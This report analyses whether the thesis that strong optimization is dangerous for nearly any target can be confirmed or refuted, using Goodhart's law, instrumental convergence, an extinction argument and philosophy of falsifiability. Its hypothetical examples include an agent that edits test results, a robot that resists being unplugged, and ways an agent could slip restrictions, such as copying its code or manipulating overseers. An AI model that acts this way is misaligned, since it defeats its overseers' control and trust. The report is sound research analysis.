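# What observations could confirm or refute the claim that strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target

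## The claim that strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target

Optimization is the search, within a set of options, for one that scores highly on a chosen measure. A route planner might search for the shortest route, and a poultry breeder for the hens that lay the most eggs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes optimization in much the same way. The target is whatever the process selects for, whether a goal, a reward or a score. Optimization strength is how far the process pushes outcomes toward that target. Some writers on AI risk hold that a sufficiently strong optimizer is dangerous for virtually any target, even one that sounds harmless. This report calls that claim the target-independence thesis. If it is true, choosing a modest or well-meant target does little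 to make a strong optimizer safe.

Many AI systems learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. An agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The training process is an optimizer that searches among policies, and the trained policy may itself be an optimizer that searches among plans. The two may have different targets. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the objective developers write down only approximates their intent, and that training then fails to instil even that objective robustly.

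Suppose a school gives a software agent the job of raising its pupils' scores on the yearly mathematics test. The agent can plan lessons, order materials, write to parents and run the school's computers. The school wants pupils to know more mathematics, but knowledge is hard to measure, so test scores serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the agent's designers want. Under gentle optimization the proxy works, since extra tutoring raises both scores and knowledge. Under stronger optimization, the agent may find that drilling last year's question types raises scores faster than teaching does. Under still stronger optimization, it may find that it can raise scores by keeping weak pupils home on test day or editing the results file. Schools run by people already show the early part of this pattern. Brookings, in *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, reports that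 gains on high-stakes tests outpace gains on low-stakes ones, which suggests that the high-stakes scores overstate what pupils have mastered.

This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose 1975 remark usually circulates as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways it happens, and the school can illustrate all of them:

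- Regressional: the top scorer was partly lucky, so selecting on scores selects for luck as well as knowledge.
- Causal: pupils with many books at home score well, so the agent posts books to every home, and scores do not move, because the books were never the cause.
- Extremal: practice goes with learning across ordinary schools, but the agent schedules fourteen hours of it a day, far outside the range where anyone observed the link.
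- Adversarial: a tutoring firm works out how the agent rates lessons and designs lessons to fool it.

Demski and Garrabrant add that these tend to appear in roughly the order given here as optimization gets stronger, and that in the extremal case, weak optimization may give no sign of the later breakdown.

Goodhart's law alone falls well short of establishing the thesis, because a measure that fails under optimization can be merely useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure does nothing for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur (the tail of the distribution), with long tails favouring the strong law. Even if the proxy fails, concluding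 that the result is worse than before therefore requires a fact about the errors, and concluding that the population would die requires much more.

### Why the target is supposed not to matter

The usual argument for the claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means, such as resources, survival and freedom of action, serve many different final goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own scoring almost any action that keeps it running beats one that lets somebody unplug it. Space, time, matter and free energy help with nearly every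 goal, including chess, and a chess score doesn't count the harm to whoever had those things first. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to drivers, who nearly all need fuel wherever they are going. The danger it describes comes from indifference and doesn't require malice.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form and paired it with a second one. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent system to drop a silly goal for a kind one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent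 agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom applied this even to a goal as small as making 32 paperclips. An agent that maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) could make the paperclips and then spend more resources checking the count repeatedly. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as nothing else offers more.

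Bostrom also qualified his argument, though later accounts often omit the qualifications. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces equally powerful rivals. Convergence predicts which intermediate aims an agent will have but not what it will do about them, and in some situations the best way to serve them is to promote human welfare, at least until the situation changes. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that philosophers have offered several competing ones.

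### The four-premise argument

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the thesis precisely enough to examine. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the claim that pushing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They set out one representative argument for it, which they don't claim is new or the best available, to ask what a formal model would need to contain to be useful for evaluating such an argument. The argument has four premises.

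The first premise (A1) is that any realistic attempt to specify human values will be imperfect. Nobody knows how to ground concepts such as "happiness", "human" and "being alive" in fundamental physics. The paper's example is an AI that maximizes the number of smiling humans and does best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. The premise may still apply if people correct the goal along the way, because a system that learns continually from human feedback still has a target, which is long-run human approval.

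A2 introduces instrumental convergence. Without further constraints, a misspecified goal creates an incentive to disrupt the environment, since almost anything in it can be used as raw material. Manufacturing tiny pictures might involve taking apart much of the Earth, even though the pictures themselves are harmless. The school's agent has a smaller version of the same incentive. More computing power would help it find ways to raise scores, and control of the results database would let it prevent people from correcting them.

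According to A3, such disruption kills everyone if it goes far enough, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also object to disruption they could survive, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.

The remaining option is prevention, the subject of A4. Designers could align the goal perfectly, which A1 rules out, or restrict what the agent may do, but restrictions fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could talk a human into acting for it, build a second robot that the order does not cover, upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something its makers never thought of, such as finding an input that works on a human overseer the way a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) works on a language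 model.

The argument needs all four premises, but within A4 any one of the escape routes is enough.

A1 looks like the safest premise, but it supports less than it seems to. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) grants that AI systems will not have exactly human values and asks how large the difference must be to cause a disaster. Humans differ from one another in their values, even after reflection, and people don't usually think a future shaped by someone else's values would be worthless. Someone writing human values down from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from examples do not leave out noses. If systems can learn values about as well as they learn faces, the gap that A1 guarantees could be real but tolerable. The standard reply is that optimization amplifies slight differences,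 so a gap nobody notices at ordinary strength determines the outcome at extreme strength. That reply supports a claim about extreme optimization, but it is much less useful for forecasting what a particular system will do, which requires numbers for both the size of the gap and the amount of amplification.

Only A3 and A4 concern the strength of the optimization. A system of modest ability can have a flawed target and an incentive to grab resources but be unable to do lasting damage or get past its restrictions. Even a lot of evidence for A1 and A2 can therefore leave A3 and A4 unsettled.

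Some defenders of the thesis argue, without relying on these premises, that the extreme outcomes among the vast number possible seldom include humans.

### Limit, threshold and trend

The definition can mean three quite different things, depending on how "extreme" is read. In what follows, D(G, s) means that pursuing target G with strength s is dangerous.

The limit version holds that for virtually every target G, there is some strength s_G such that D(G, s) is true whenever s is at least s_G. It doesn't specify s_G, which may be enormous and may differ between targets. The threshold version holds that D(G, s) is true for virtually every G whenever s is at least a single stated level s*. The trend version holds that dangerous behaviour becomes more frequent or more severe as s rises within the range that people can actually observe.

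Kovarik and colleagues call their claim the "weak version" because it is a claim about the limit of optimization. They contrast it with a "quantitative version", which would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause undesirable outcomes and how that amount varies with the goal. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that accompanies the paper, points out that someone may agree that optimizing an imperfect goal hard enough is fatal, yet remain sceptical about AI risk because they expect that much optimization to stay out of reach.

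Many claims that optimization becomes dangerous above a certain strength define that strength loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an instruction while missing its purpose) becomes a catastrophic risk when optimization pressure reaches "superhuman" levels, but chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades and nobody considers them a catastrophic risk. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) is more precise because it ties strength to the difficulty of a task. It considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would succeed at a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast-running software emulations of human brains. It argues that executing this plan would very probably kill everyone, because a plan that succeeds at something so hard usually involves acquiring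 great capabilities, gathering resources and removing threats.

None of this determines what happens when optimization is weaker. If the danger appears suddenly past some threshold, the limit version would be true even though the trend was flat up to that point. Extremal Goodhart is one mechanism that would produce this pattern, and Bostrom's remark about agents that cannot easily gather resources suggests the same possibility. Conversely, misbehaviour could rise steadily across every system tested so far and then level off, for example because developers get better at catching it. The trend version would then be true of the observed range, but the limit version might still be false.

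"Dangerous" also has a range of meanings. It can mean human extinction, as it does for Kovarik and colleagues, serious harm short of that, or merely behaviour that the designers did not want. The school's agent editing the results file is unwanted behaviour. If children leave school unable to do arithmetic because of it, that is harm, but still far short of extinction. People arguing about AI risk switch between these meanings in both directions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that reward hacking (scoring well on a proxy by means that defeat its purpose) and sycophancy are concerning, but deny that such behaviour supports a forecast of extinction. Whatever one makes of their wider case, that distinction is sound, because a finding about unwanted behaviour supports the extinction claim only with a further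 argument that links the two.

### Two neighbouring claims

The thesis leaves open whether AI systems will become strong enough to be dangerous, though people often hear it as a prediction that they will. Kovarik and colleagues assume agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization and stay agnostic about whether such agents are realistic. MIRI likewise argues separately that AI will far outstrip human scientific ability and that very ambitious plans are dangerous.

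Greater ability need not mean stronger optimization. Grace describes systems that reliably bring about an outcome in familiar circumstances without seizing every opportunity to do so. Such a system might run a company's marketing very well but never look for strange new ways to make a profit. Grace considers it an empirical question how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster.

The thesis is also easy to confuse with the claim that developers will fail to choose a good target. This confusion is more understandable, because A1 is close to that claim and is part of the argument. But the thesis concerns what would follow from nearly all targets, and leaves open which target developers will manage to install. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect developers to find one of the exceptions. Bostrom allowed that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values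 human welfare, though he thought it probably easier to build one that cares only about the decimals of pi. Someone could also expect developers to miss their target every time and still reject the thesis, if most near misses turn out to be harmless.

### What "virtually any" has to leave out

No sensible version of the thesis covers every target. A target that gives everything people care about its proper weight must be an exception, since pursuing it to the extreme would by definition go well for people. Targets that leave nothing to optimize, such as "shut down now" or a scoring rule that rates all outcomes equally, are also exceptions.

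It is harder to say whether the claim holds for short-term targets. Grace observes that a player who cares most about winning the current timed game has no reason to spend the clock gathering resources for better chess later. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its score counts all the games it might ever play. A target can be small without being short-term, as in the 32-paperclip example, where the agent has no deadline and keeps recounting. Making a target small may therefore not be enough to make it safe.

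"Virtually any" means a large share, and a share depends on how one weights the possibilities. MIRI specifies a random draw from all writable plans, weighted by length, and says that the vast majority of successful ones, though not all, are dangerous. Developers, however, do not draw at random. They train on human text and human judgements, and they discard systems that behave badly in testing. MIRI argues in its essay that current methods produce things more like random plans than like the plans of very clever humans, but this is a further claim about machine learning and could be false even if the claim about random plans is true. Anyone who advances the thesis needs to give the weighting, or list the exceptions, before looking at results. Otherwise they could dismiss every counterexample by calling each target that turns out safe an exception.

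## What the words "sufficiently strong" do to testability

A defender of the thesis can respond to a harmless system by saying it wasn't strong enough, without having to call its target an exception. Under the limit version, this reply is always available because that version doesn't specify a level of strength. Findings can still make the claim less probable, though critics who call it untestable are right that no finite set of findings can refute it.

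As a reminder, the limit version is:

For virtually every target G, there is a strength s_G such that every system optimizing G with strength at least s_G is dangerous.

"For every" and "there is" are quantifiers, words that specify how many things a claim covers, and their order determines what a test can confirm or refute.

### Why no finite record settles it

Suppose a laboratory records the target and strength of each system it tests, and whether the system proved dangerous. It runs the school's score-raising agent at strengths from 1 to 1,000 on some agreed scale and finds no harm. To refute the limit version for test scores, the laboratory would have to rule out every possible value of s_G, but these runs rule out only values up to 1,000. Testing at higher strengths would not solve the problem, because any finite record has a highest strength and s_G may lie above it. The same is true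 of every other target in the record, and the record has no data on untested targets.

Observations can't prove the limit version either, but for a different reason. Suppose the agent was tested at strengths from 100 to 1,000 and did harm at every one. The limit version requires danger at all strengths above s_G, and the danger might still vanish at 2,000. For example, an agent of middling ability might wipe the school's attendance records while trying to tidy them, while a more able one might tidy them safely.

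The claim that a single threshold exists above which virtually every target is dangerous fits the same records as the claim that virtually every target has its own threshold, because neither specifies a number. The single-threshold claim is stronger if there are infinitely many targets, since their separate thresholds might have no maximum, but it is no easier to test. If someone instead claims that danger begins at 500 for every target outside a stated list of exceptions, one harmless run at 1,000 with any other target refutes the claim.

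### If danger never falls as strength rises

Many people who accept the thesis would probably add the assumption that if any system optimizing G is dangerous at some strength, every system optimizing G at that strength or above is dangerous too. This makes the last "for every" in the formula redundant, so for a given target the claim reduces to "some system optimizing G is dangerous at some strength". One dangerous case would confirm that claim, but no number of safe cases could refute it.

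Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, give an example from computing with the same logical structure. Someone watching an unknown program can verify that it halts by seeing it halt, but no amount of watching can verify that it will never halt. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some method of inquiry never errs and settles on the hypothesis exactly when it is true, and refutable if its denial is verifiable. Given the assumption, "test scores are a dangerous target at some strength" is verifiable but not refutable, because one dangerous case would prove it and no number of safe cases would disprove it. Its denial, "test scores are a safe target at every strength", is therefore refutable but not verifiable. This asymmetry comes from the logical form of the two claims and is not evidence for either.

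The assumption may be false. Even if a stronger optimizer can find every plan a weaker one can, it can also find others, and one of those might score higher and hurt nobody. The assumption also implies that target and strength alone determine how a system behaves, but two equally strong systems may differ in what their operators let them access. Even if the assumption is true, a dangerous case involving test scores doesn't show whether strong optimization for winning at chess is dangerous. If there are infinitely many possible targets, no finite set of observations can prove the claim about virtually all of them.

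If "dangerous" means extinction, the claim is even harder to test. Kovarik and colleagues argue that people should not test the hypothesis empirically unless they are already confident it is false. They add that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if the risk is real. Only extinction would verify the claim, and nobody would survive to record it, so any harm people can record is a lesser one.

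### Unicorns and solvents

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by some possible observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of a claim that no observation could refute. Failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. The claim that test scores become a dangerous target at some strength of optimization has the same form, since finding no danger at one strength does not show that there is none at others.

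Popper thought that an unfalsifiable claim could still be meaningful and true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought such claims could be useful in science and could become scientific once someone found a way to test them. His example was Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun, which at first yielded no prediction that could have failed. Critics have also called MIRI's views unfalsifiable, but that word describes the form of a claim and leaves its truth open.

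The limit version is harder to test than the unicorn claim because it puts "for virtually every" in front of "there is". The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, a self-described convinced Popperian, called claims of this form "all-and-some" statements in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957). His main example, borrowed from Carl Hempel, was "every substance has a solvent". Finding something that dissolves a stubborn metal adds one instance in the statement's favor, but failing to find it doesn't refute the statement, because an untried solvent might work. If we assume that danger never falls as optimization gets stronger, the limit version becomes a similar statement, that virtually every target has a strength at which optimizing for it is dangerous.

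Watkins compared such doctrines to the statement that a house is haunted. A watcher who hears rustling can take it as a sign of a ghost, but hearing nothing doesn't refute the statement, since ghosts are often said to be invisible. He noticed that people sometimes treat a very few confirming instances as a triumphant vindication. People who believe the limit version can do the same, because one agent that edits its own score file is easier to remember than a thousand that did their work and stopped.

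He also arranged claims into four kinds according to what observation can do to them. Each kind has a counterpart in claims about optimization:

| Form of the claim | Example about optimization | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists within a region that people can search | One of these 40 systems is dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| General law | Every system above strength 500 is dangerous | Yes | No |
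| Something exists somewhere | Some system that optimizes test scores is dangerous | No | Yes |
| All-and-some | Every target has a strength at which some system is dangerous | No | No |

An all-and-some statement becomes a general law when somebody specifies the relation between its two halves. Watkins contrasted "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". If "mother" means the person to whom an umbilical cord once joined you, investigators can trace a life back to its start and might, in principle, find someone who grew in a test tube and had no mother. Nothing in the soul-mate claim specifies where to look, so failing to find a soul-mate doesn't count against it. The limit version has the same problem until somebody specifies how strong the optimization must be.

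A wider theory can also help people know what to look for. Chemists failed to find element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. Similarly, a theory of how optimizers become dangerous might predict signs that people could look for in optimizers well below the threshold.

### What the long run can settle

Some hypotheses can be investigated even though no finite record can prove or refute them. Formal learning theory studies which methods of investigation are sure to reach the truth eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of two rival hypotheses, that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. Any finite sample fits both, because the birds that don't match a hypothesis may be its exceptions. Yet if one of the hypotheses is true, an investigator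 can find it by starting with either and switching whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. Because there are only finitely many exceptions, this rule eventually settles on the right answer. But "no bell tolls", as William James put it, when that happens, so the investigator can't be sure that it has.

If strength comes in whole-numbered levels, the limit version for a single target is a swan hypothesis. It says that every level from s_G up is dangerous, which leaves only finitely many levels that could be safe. A laboratory that worked its way up the levels indefinitely could therefore settle the question, provided that beyond some level either all are dangerous or all are safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* treats the matching condition for swans, that one colour eventually takes over, as background knowledge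 that the inquirer brings to the problem.

Without that condition, danger and safety might alternate forever, but a weaker guarantee remains. Genin and Kelly call a method a limiting verifier if it converges to belief in a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis is true, though it may make mistakes along the way. For the limit version, the laboratory could always conjecture that every level above the highest safe result so far is dangerous. If the limit version is true, the safe results eventually stop and the conjecture no longer changes; otherwise, the laboratory keeps revising it forever.

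The theory also clarifies how the limit and threshold versions are related. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method can reliably find the right hypothesis in a set only if each hypothesis amounts to a string of refutable claims joined by "or". The swan hypothesis becomes "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are", and so on. For a given target, the limit version becomes "danger is unbroken from level 1 up, or from level 2 up, or from level 3 up", and so on. Each of these is a threshold claim, and one safe system at or above its level refutes it. Anyone who believes the limit version already believes that at least one of these threshold claims is true, so a sceptic can fairly ask which one.

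Real agents behave differently from one run to the next, so even a threshold claim usually has to be about rates. Genin and Kelly point out that a random sample is often logically compatible with every statistical hypothesis. Refutation then means rejecting the claim with a small, known chance of error. For example, twenty independent runs above strength 500 with no harm would be strong grounds to reject the claim that at least half of all such runs do harm, because if the claim were true, the chance of that result would be less than one in a million.

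Eventual convergence is little help in deciding whether to build the next system, because it has no set date and requires testing at ever higher levels of optimization. Physical limits on computing may end that testing, and a fatal result would end it too.

### The circular reading

If "sufficiently strong" means "strong enough to be dangerous", the thesis is only that optimizers strong enough to be dangerous are dangerous, which is trivially true. Probably nobody would define the phrase that way on purpose, but people can end up doing so if they call each harmless system "not strong enough" when their only evidence is that it was harmless.

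By contrast, the claim "a sufficiently heavy load will break any rope" has content, because a scale gives the weight of a load whether or not the rope breaks. A rigger can hang heavier and heavier loads from samples of one kind of rope, find that the samples snap at around 900 kilograms, and warn a customer not to lift a one-tonne piano with it. If the rope then holds five tonnes, the rigger was wrong, and nobody can defend the warning by saying that five tonnes wasn't really heavy. A rigger who judged weight by whether the rope broke could never be wrong, and customers would learn nothing from the warnings.

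The thesis needs a way to measure strength before anyone checks for harm. Measuring how far a process pushes outcomes toward its target meets this requirement, since it is logically possible for an agent to raise test scores enormously without hurting anyone. MIRI's approach of grading plans by the difficulty of what they achieve also meets it. Other definitions are partly circular. If a strong optimizer is defined as one that can get past any restriction people impose, then the fourth premise of the extinction argument (A4), that restrictions fail, is true by definition, and the open question becomes whether anyone will ever build such an optimizer.

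Even the limit version has some content if strength is measured independently. Watkins considered the objection that all-and-some statements are disguised definitions because they are compatible with every possible observation, and replied that they still conflict with some scientific hypotheses. "Every substance has a solvent" is compatible with the report that nobody has ever seen gold dissolve, but not with the hypothesis that gold is insoluble, which can itself be tested. (Watkins returned to doctrines of this kind in "Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics", *Mind*, 1958.) The limit version likewise conflicts with any law on which the harm from optimizing a target levels off at a tolerable amount. If such a law survived severe testing, we would have good reason to give up the limit version for that target, even though no single observation contradicts that version directly.

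That makes theory an alternative to building ever stronger systems, though it may be a hard one. Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model for evaluating the extinction argument must, among other things, let the agent dismantle almost anything in its surroundings and include outcomes that represent human extinction. Many existing test environments lack such outcomes. Each requirement seems to make the model more complex, and they suspect that a model that meets them all may be too complicated to analyze rigorously. Extinction by AI might then be "invisible" to current scientific methods whether or not the danger is real. They see some hope in splitting the problem into parts that simpler models can handle.

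### How an irrefutable claim can lose probability

Most evidence can make a thesis more or less probable but can't refute it. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the thesis is true, divided by its probability if the thesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the thesis before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio below 1 makes the thesis less probable, but only a ratio of zero refutes it.

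In a hypothetical case, someone gives the thesis a 50% chance of being true. This person thinks that if it is true, a single threshold of strength applies to all the targets under test, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. If the thesis is false, no danger appears at any strength. The example also assumes that tests would reveal any danger present. Laboratories then push systems through the first four of the ten orders, and nothing bad happens.

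The chance of four safe orders was 6 in 10 if the thesis is true, because the threshold had to lie in the remaining six, and 1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, so even odds become 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 37.5%. After eight safe orders, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability is 16.7%. In general, starting from even odds, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in N orders and the first k are safe, the thesis has probability (N − k)/(2N − k).

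Someone else might spread their probability for the threshold evenly over a hundred orders. Four safe orders would then have a 96% chance even if the thesis were true, so observing them lowers the probability of the thesis only from 50% to 49%. Watkins made the same point with mermaids. If a mermaid exists somewhere in a region, people who search all of it are certain to find her, but if they can search only a random tenth, their chance is 0.1. That chance shrinks as the region grows, and he concluded that once the region is infinite, the bare statement that a mermaid exists supports no expectations.

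That conclusion is too strong for anyone who has a view about where to look. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so nobody can spread them evenly over an infinite range, and most of the total must lie within some finite part of it. Suppose a third person puts half the probability in the first ten orders, a quarter in the next ten, an eighth in the ten after that, and so on without end, spreading it evenly within each block. This person's claim really is irrefutable, since some probability always remains above whatever anyone has tested. It loses ground all the same:

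| Safe results through | Threshold within 10 orders | Threshold within 100 orders | No upper limit, halving every 10 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 orders | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 orders | 37.5% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| 8 orders | 16.7% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| 10 orders | 0% | 47.4% | 33.3% |
| 20 orders | 0% | 44.4% | 20.0% |

Four orders of magnitude without danger would lower the hundred-order believer's confidence least, but this believer also has less reason for urgency. At the outset, the ten-order believer has to expect a 20% chance of danger within the first four orders (half of 4 in 10), while the hundred-order believer has to expect only 2%. A hundred orders of magnitude is a larger factor than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so on many measures of strength most of that range may be unreachable. A person can reasonably hold the thesis in this form, but can't also use it to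 warn about next year's systems.

The next step can become more likely to bring danger even as the thesis becomes less likely to be true. For the ten-order believer, the chance that the next order brings danger starts at 5%, then rises to 6.25% after four safe orders and 8.3% after eight. It rises because, if the thesis is true, fewer orders remain in which the threshold could lie. This result depends on the even spread. For someone who thinks low thresholds are much more likely than high ones, the chance of danger at the next step can fall along with the probability of the thesis.

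The example favors the thesis by letting a single dangerous result prove it. In reality, systems can do harm for reasons unconnected with the thesis, such as a badly chosen target or incompetence. Suppose there is a 20% chance of seeing danger in the first four orders even if the thesis is false. Four safe orders then reduce the thesis's probability from 50% to 42.9%, and a dangerous result raises it only to 66.7%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the original 50%, so if a dangerous result would support the thesis, a safe one has to count against it, at least a little. Someone who cites the agent that edited its score file as evidence therefore cannot treat the well-behaved agents as irrelevant.

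Popper would have rejected this calculation, because he denied that evidence can show that a theory is true or even likely. He had a point, even if one doesn't go that far. The result in the example depends on a statement of where the threshold might be, and the limit version contains no such statement. The safe results count against the limit version only when it is combined with someone's opinion about s_G. But people who worry about strong optimizers, and people who don't, usually have such an opinion and can write it down.

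### Moving the range

People who hold the thesis have to write down where they expect the danger threshold to lie before the results arrive. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 50% chance and expects the threshold within the next ten orders of magnitude. After four orders prove safe, they say the threshold must lie within ten orders of the new level, so the thesis still has a 50% chance. If they do the same after every four safe orders, the probability never falls, however high the tests go, because they keep replacing their original opinion with one chosen to fit the results.

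If the believer now thinks the first range was too narrow, they should redo the calculation from the beginning. An even spread over fourteen orders gives the thesis a probability of 41.7% after four safe orders. This is higher than 37.5% but still below 50%, because the wider range also included the four orders that turned out to be safe. Someone who had said in advance that the threshold lay between the fifth and fourteenth orders would rightly lose no confidence after four safe orders, but safe results through the fourteenth would refute their claim outright.

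Revising a theory after a surprise can be legitimate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Popper's example of Uranus, which strayed from the path that Newton's laws seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper contrasted this with the Marxists of his day, who in his view explained the survival of capitalism by blaming counter-revolutionaries, without saying which actions were responsible or what to expect next. Banno (2020), in *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics*, a forum thread about Watkins's paper of the same name, gives the example of the claim that there is a flying saucer in an American military base. If people search the known bases and don't find it, a believer can always say it is in another, secret base.

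A defender of the thesis could do what the astronomers did. Suppose laboratories had measured strength by training compute, and it then turned out that most of the extra compute had gone into memorizing facts and hardly any into searching for better plans. The defender could fairly say that the safe results covered less of the range than everyone had thought. But the defender would need evidence for this correction besides the safe results themselves, and would have to specify a new range, on the better measure, in which the next tests could count against the thesis.

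## Whether the thesis owes advance predictions

People could come to trust a theory about very strong optimizers before anyone builds one, if they used it to make surprising predictions about weaker optimizers that came true. Critics of the target-independence thesis often complain that it has no such record. The fullest argument over this complaint is a 2021 written conversation between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

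Ngo and Yudkowsky both began from the view that a large amount of "consequentialism", meaning the choice of actions for their predicted outcomes, is very dangerous. Ngo doubted that this helped much in predicting what the first AI systems would be like. He cited the precedent of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps redesigning itself to become smarter. Yudkowsky had argued for years that this was important, but developers then got powerful systems without it, by training large networks on a lot of hardware. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been right about its own subject and that other things had happened first. Ngo answered that an argument that silently assumes nothing else will get in the way is a bad argument about what will happen, and Yudkowsky granted this. The limit version of the thesis could likewise be true and still be a poor guide to the next ten years.

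### What Ngo asked for

Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky described the theory in everyday terms, as the idea that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. The usual case for the target-independence thesis relies on this theory, though the two are distinct. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, keeps recounting its 32 paperclips because it maximizes expected utility.

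Yudkowsky's main answer was that the theory seldom yields new predictions, because people had already reached most of them by common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy orgasms. A critic will say that everybody knew that. Yet creatures might just as easily have craved rolling down hills, and in Yudkowsky's view no other theory of the mind specifically predicts the pleasure they do have. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that if a regulation stops somebody from making money one way, that person will look for a way round it. (This is close to premise A4 of the extinction argument, that restrictions fail against a capable agent.)

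Ngo agreed that old data can support a theory, but he worried that people who fit a theory to known facts tend to overestimate how strongly those facts favour an elegant idea. He thought advance predictions were close to the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, so one has to reason from them even though their results are already known. Ngo thought that having only two examples made the lack of successful predictions about them a bigger omission.

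Yudkowsky is right that a familiar fact can be strong evidence, because a likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when the fact was learned. But it is hard to estimate honestly how probable the fact would have been if the theory were true once the answer is known. Suppose most people had obeyed the regulation and stayed poor. A believer in the theory could have said that these people valued honesty above money, which also fits expected utility theory. If the theory fits both outcomes equally well, neither is much evidence for it. Writing the prediction down beforehand stops the believer from choosing an explanation to fit the outcome.

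Social scientists have long faced this problem with rational choice theory, which is roughly their term for the idea that Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing. *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the theory as unfalsifiable and also as central to understanding much of the social world. The theory has been useful, but nobody would risk human survival on its forecast for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

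### The prediction about trained networks

Yudkowsky offered one advance prediction. He said that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the possible paths to them, and will use roughly the product of those weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. He qualified this with "by default, usually, roughly". Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded.

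Whether this claim can be refuted depends on how people measure the weights in an agent's utility function. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest value to whatever the agent did. A real test therefore has to infer the weights from some of the agent's choices and use them to predict others.

Suppose the school's score-raising agent prefers a certain gain of 4 points to a 50% chance of gaining 10. If u is the value it places on a gain, with u(0) = 0, then u(4) > 0.5 × u(10). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u(4) > 0.25 × u(10), so the agent must also prefer a 50% chance of 4 points to a 25% chance of 10. If it chooses the chance of 10 instead, it violates expected utility theory, whatever value it places on each gain. People often make this kind of switch, and the economist Maurice Allais described a famous example in 1953.

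So the theory rules out some behavior, and humans, one of Yudkowsky's two examples, sometimes violate it. His wording, "usually, roughly", allows for that, but he didn't say how many violations by a trained network would make the prediction wrong. Without a number, a believer and a critic could look at the same network and both claim to be right.

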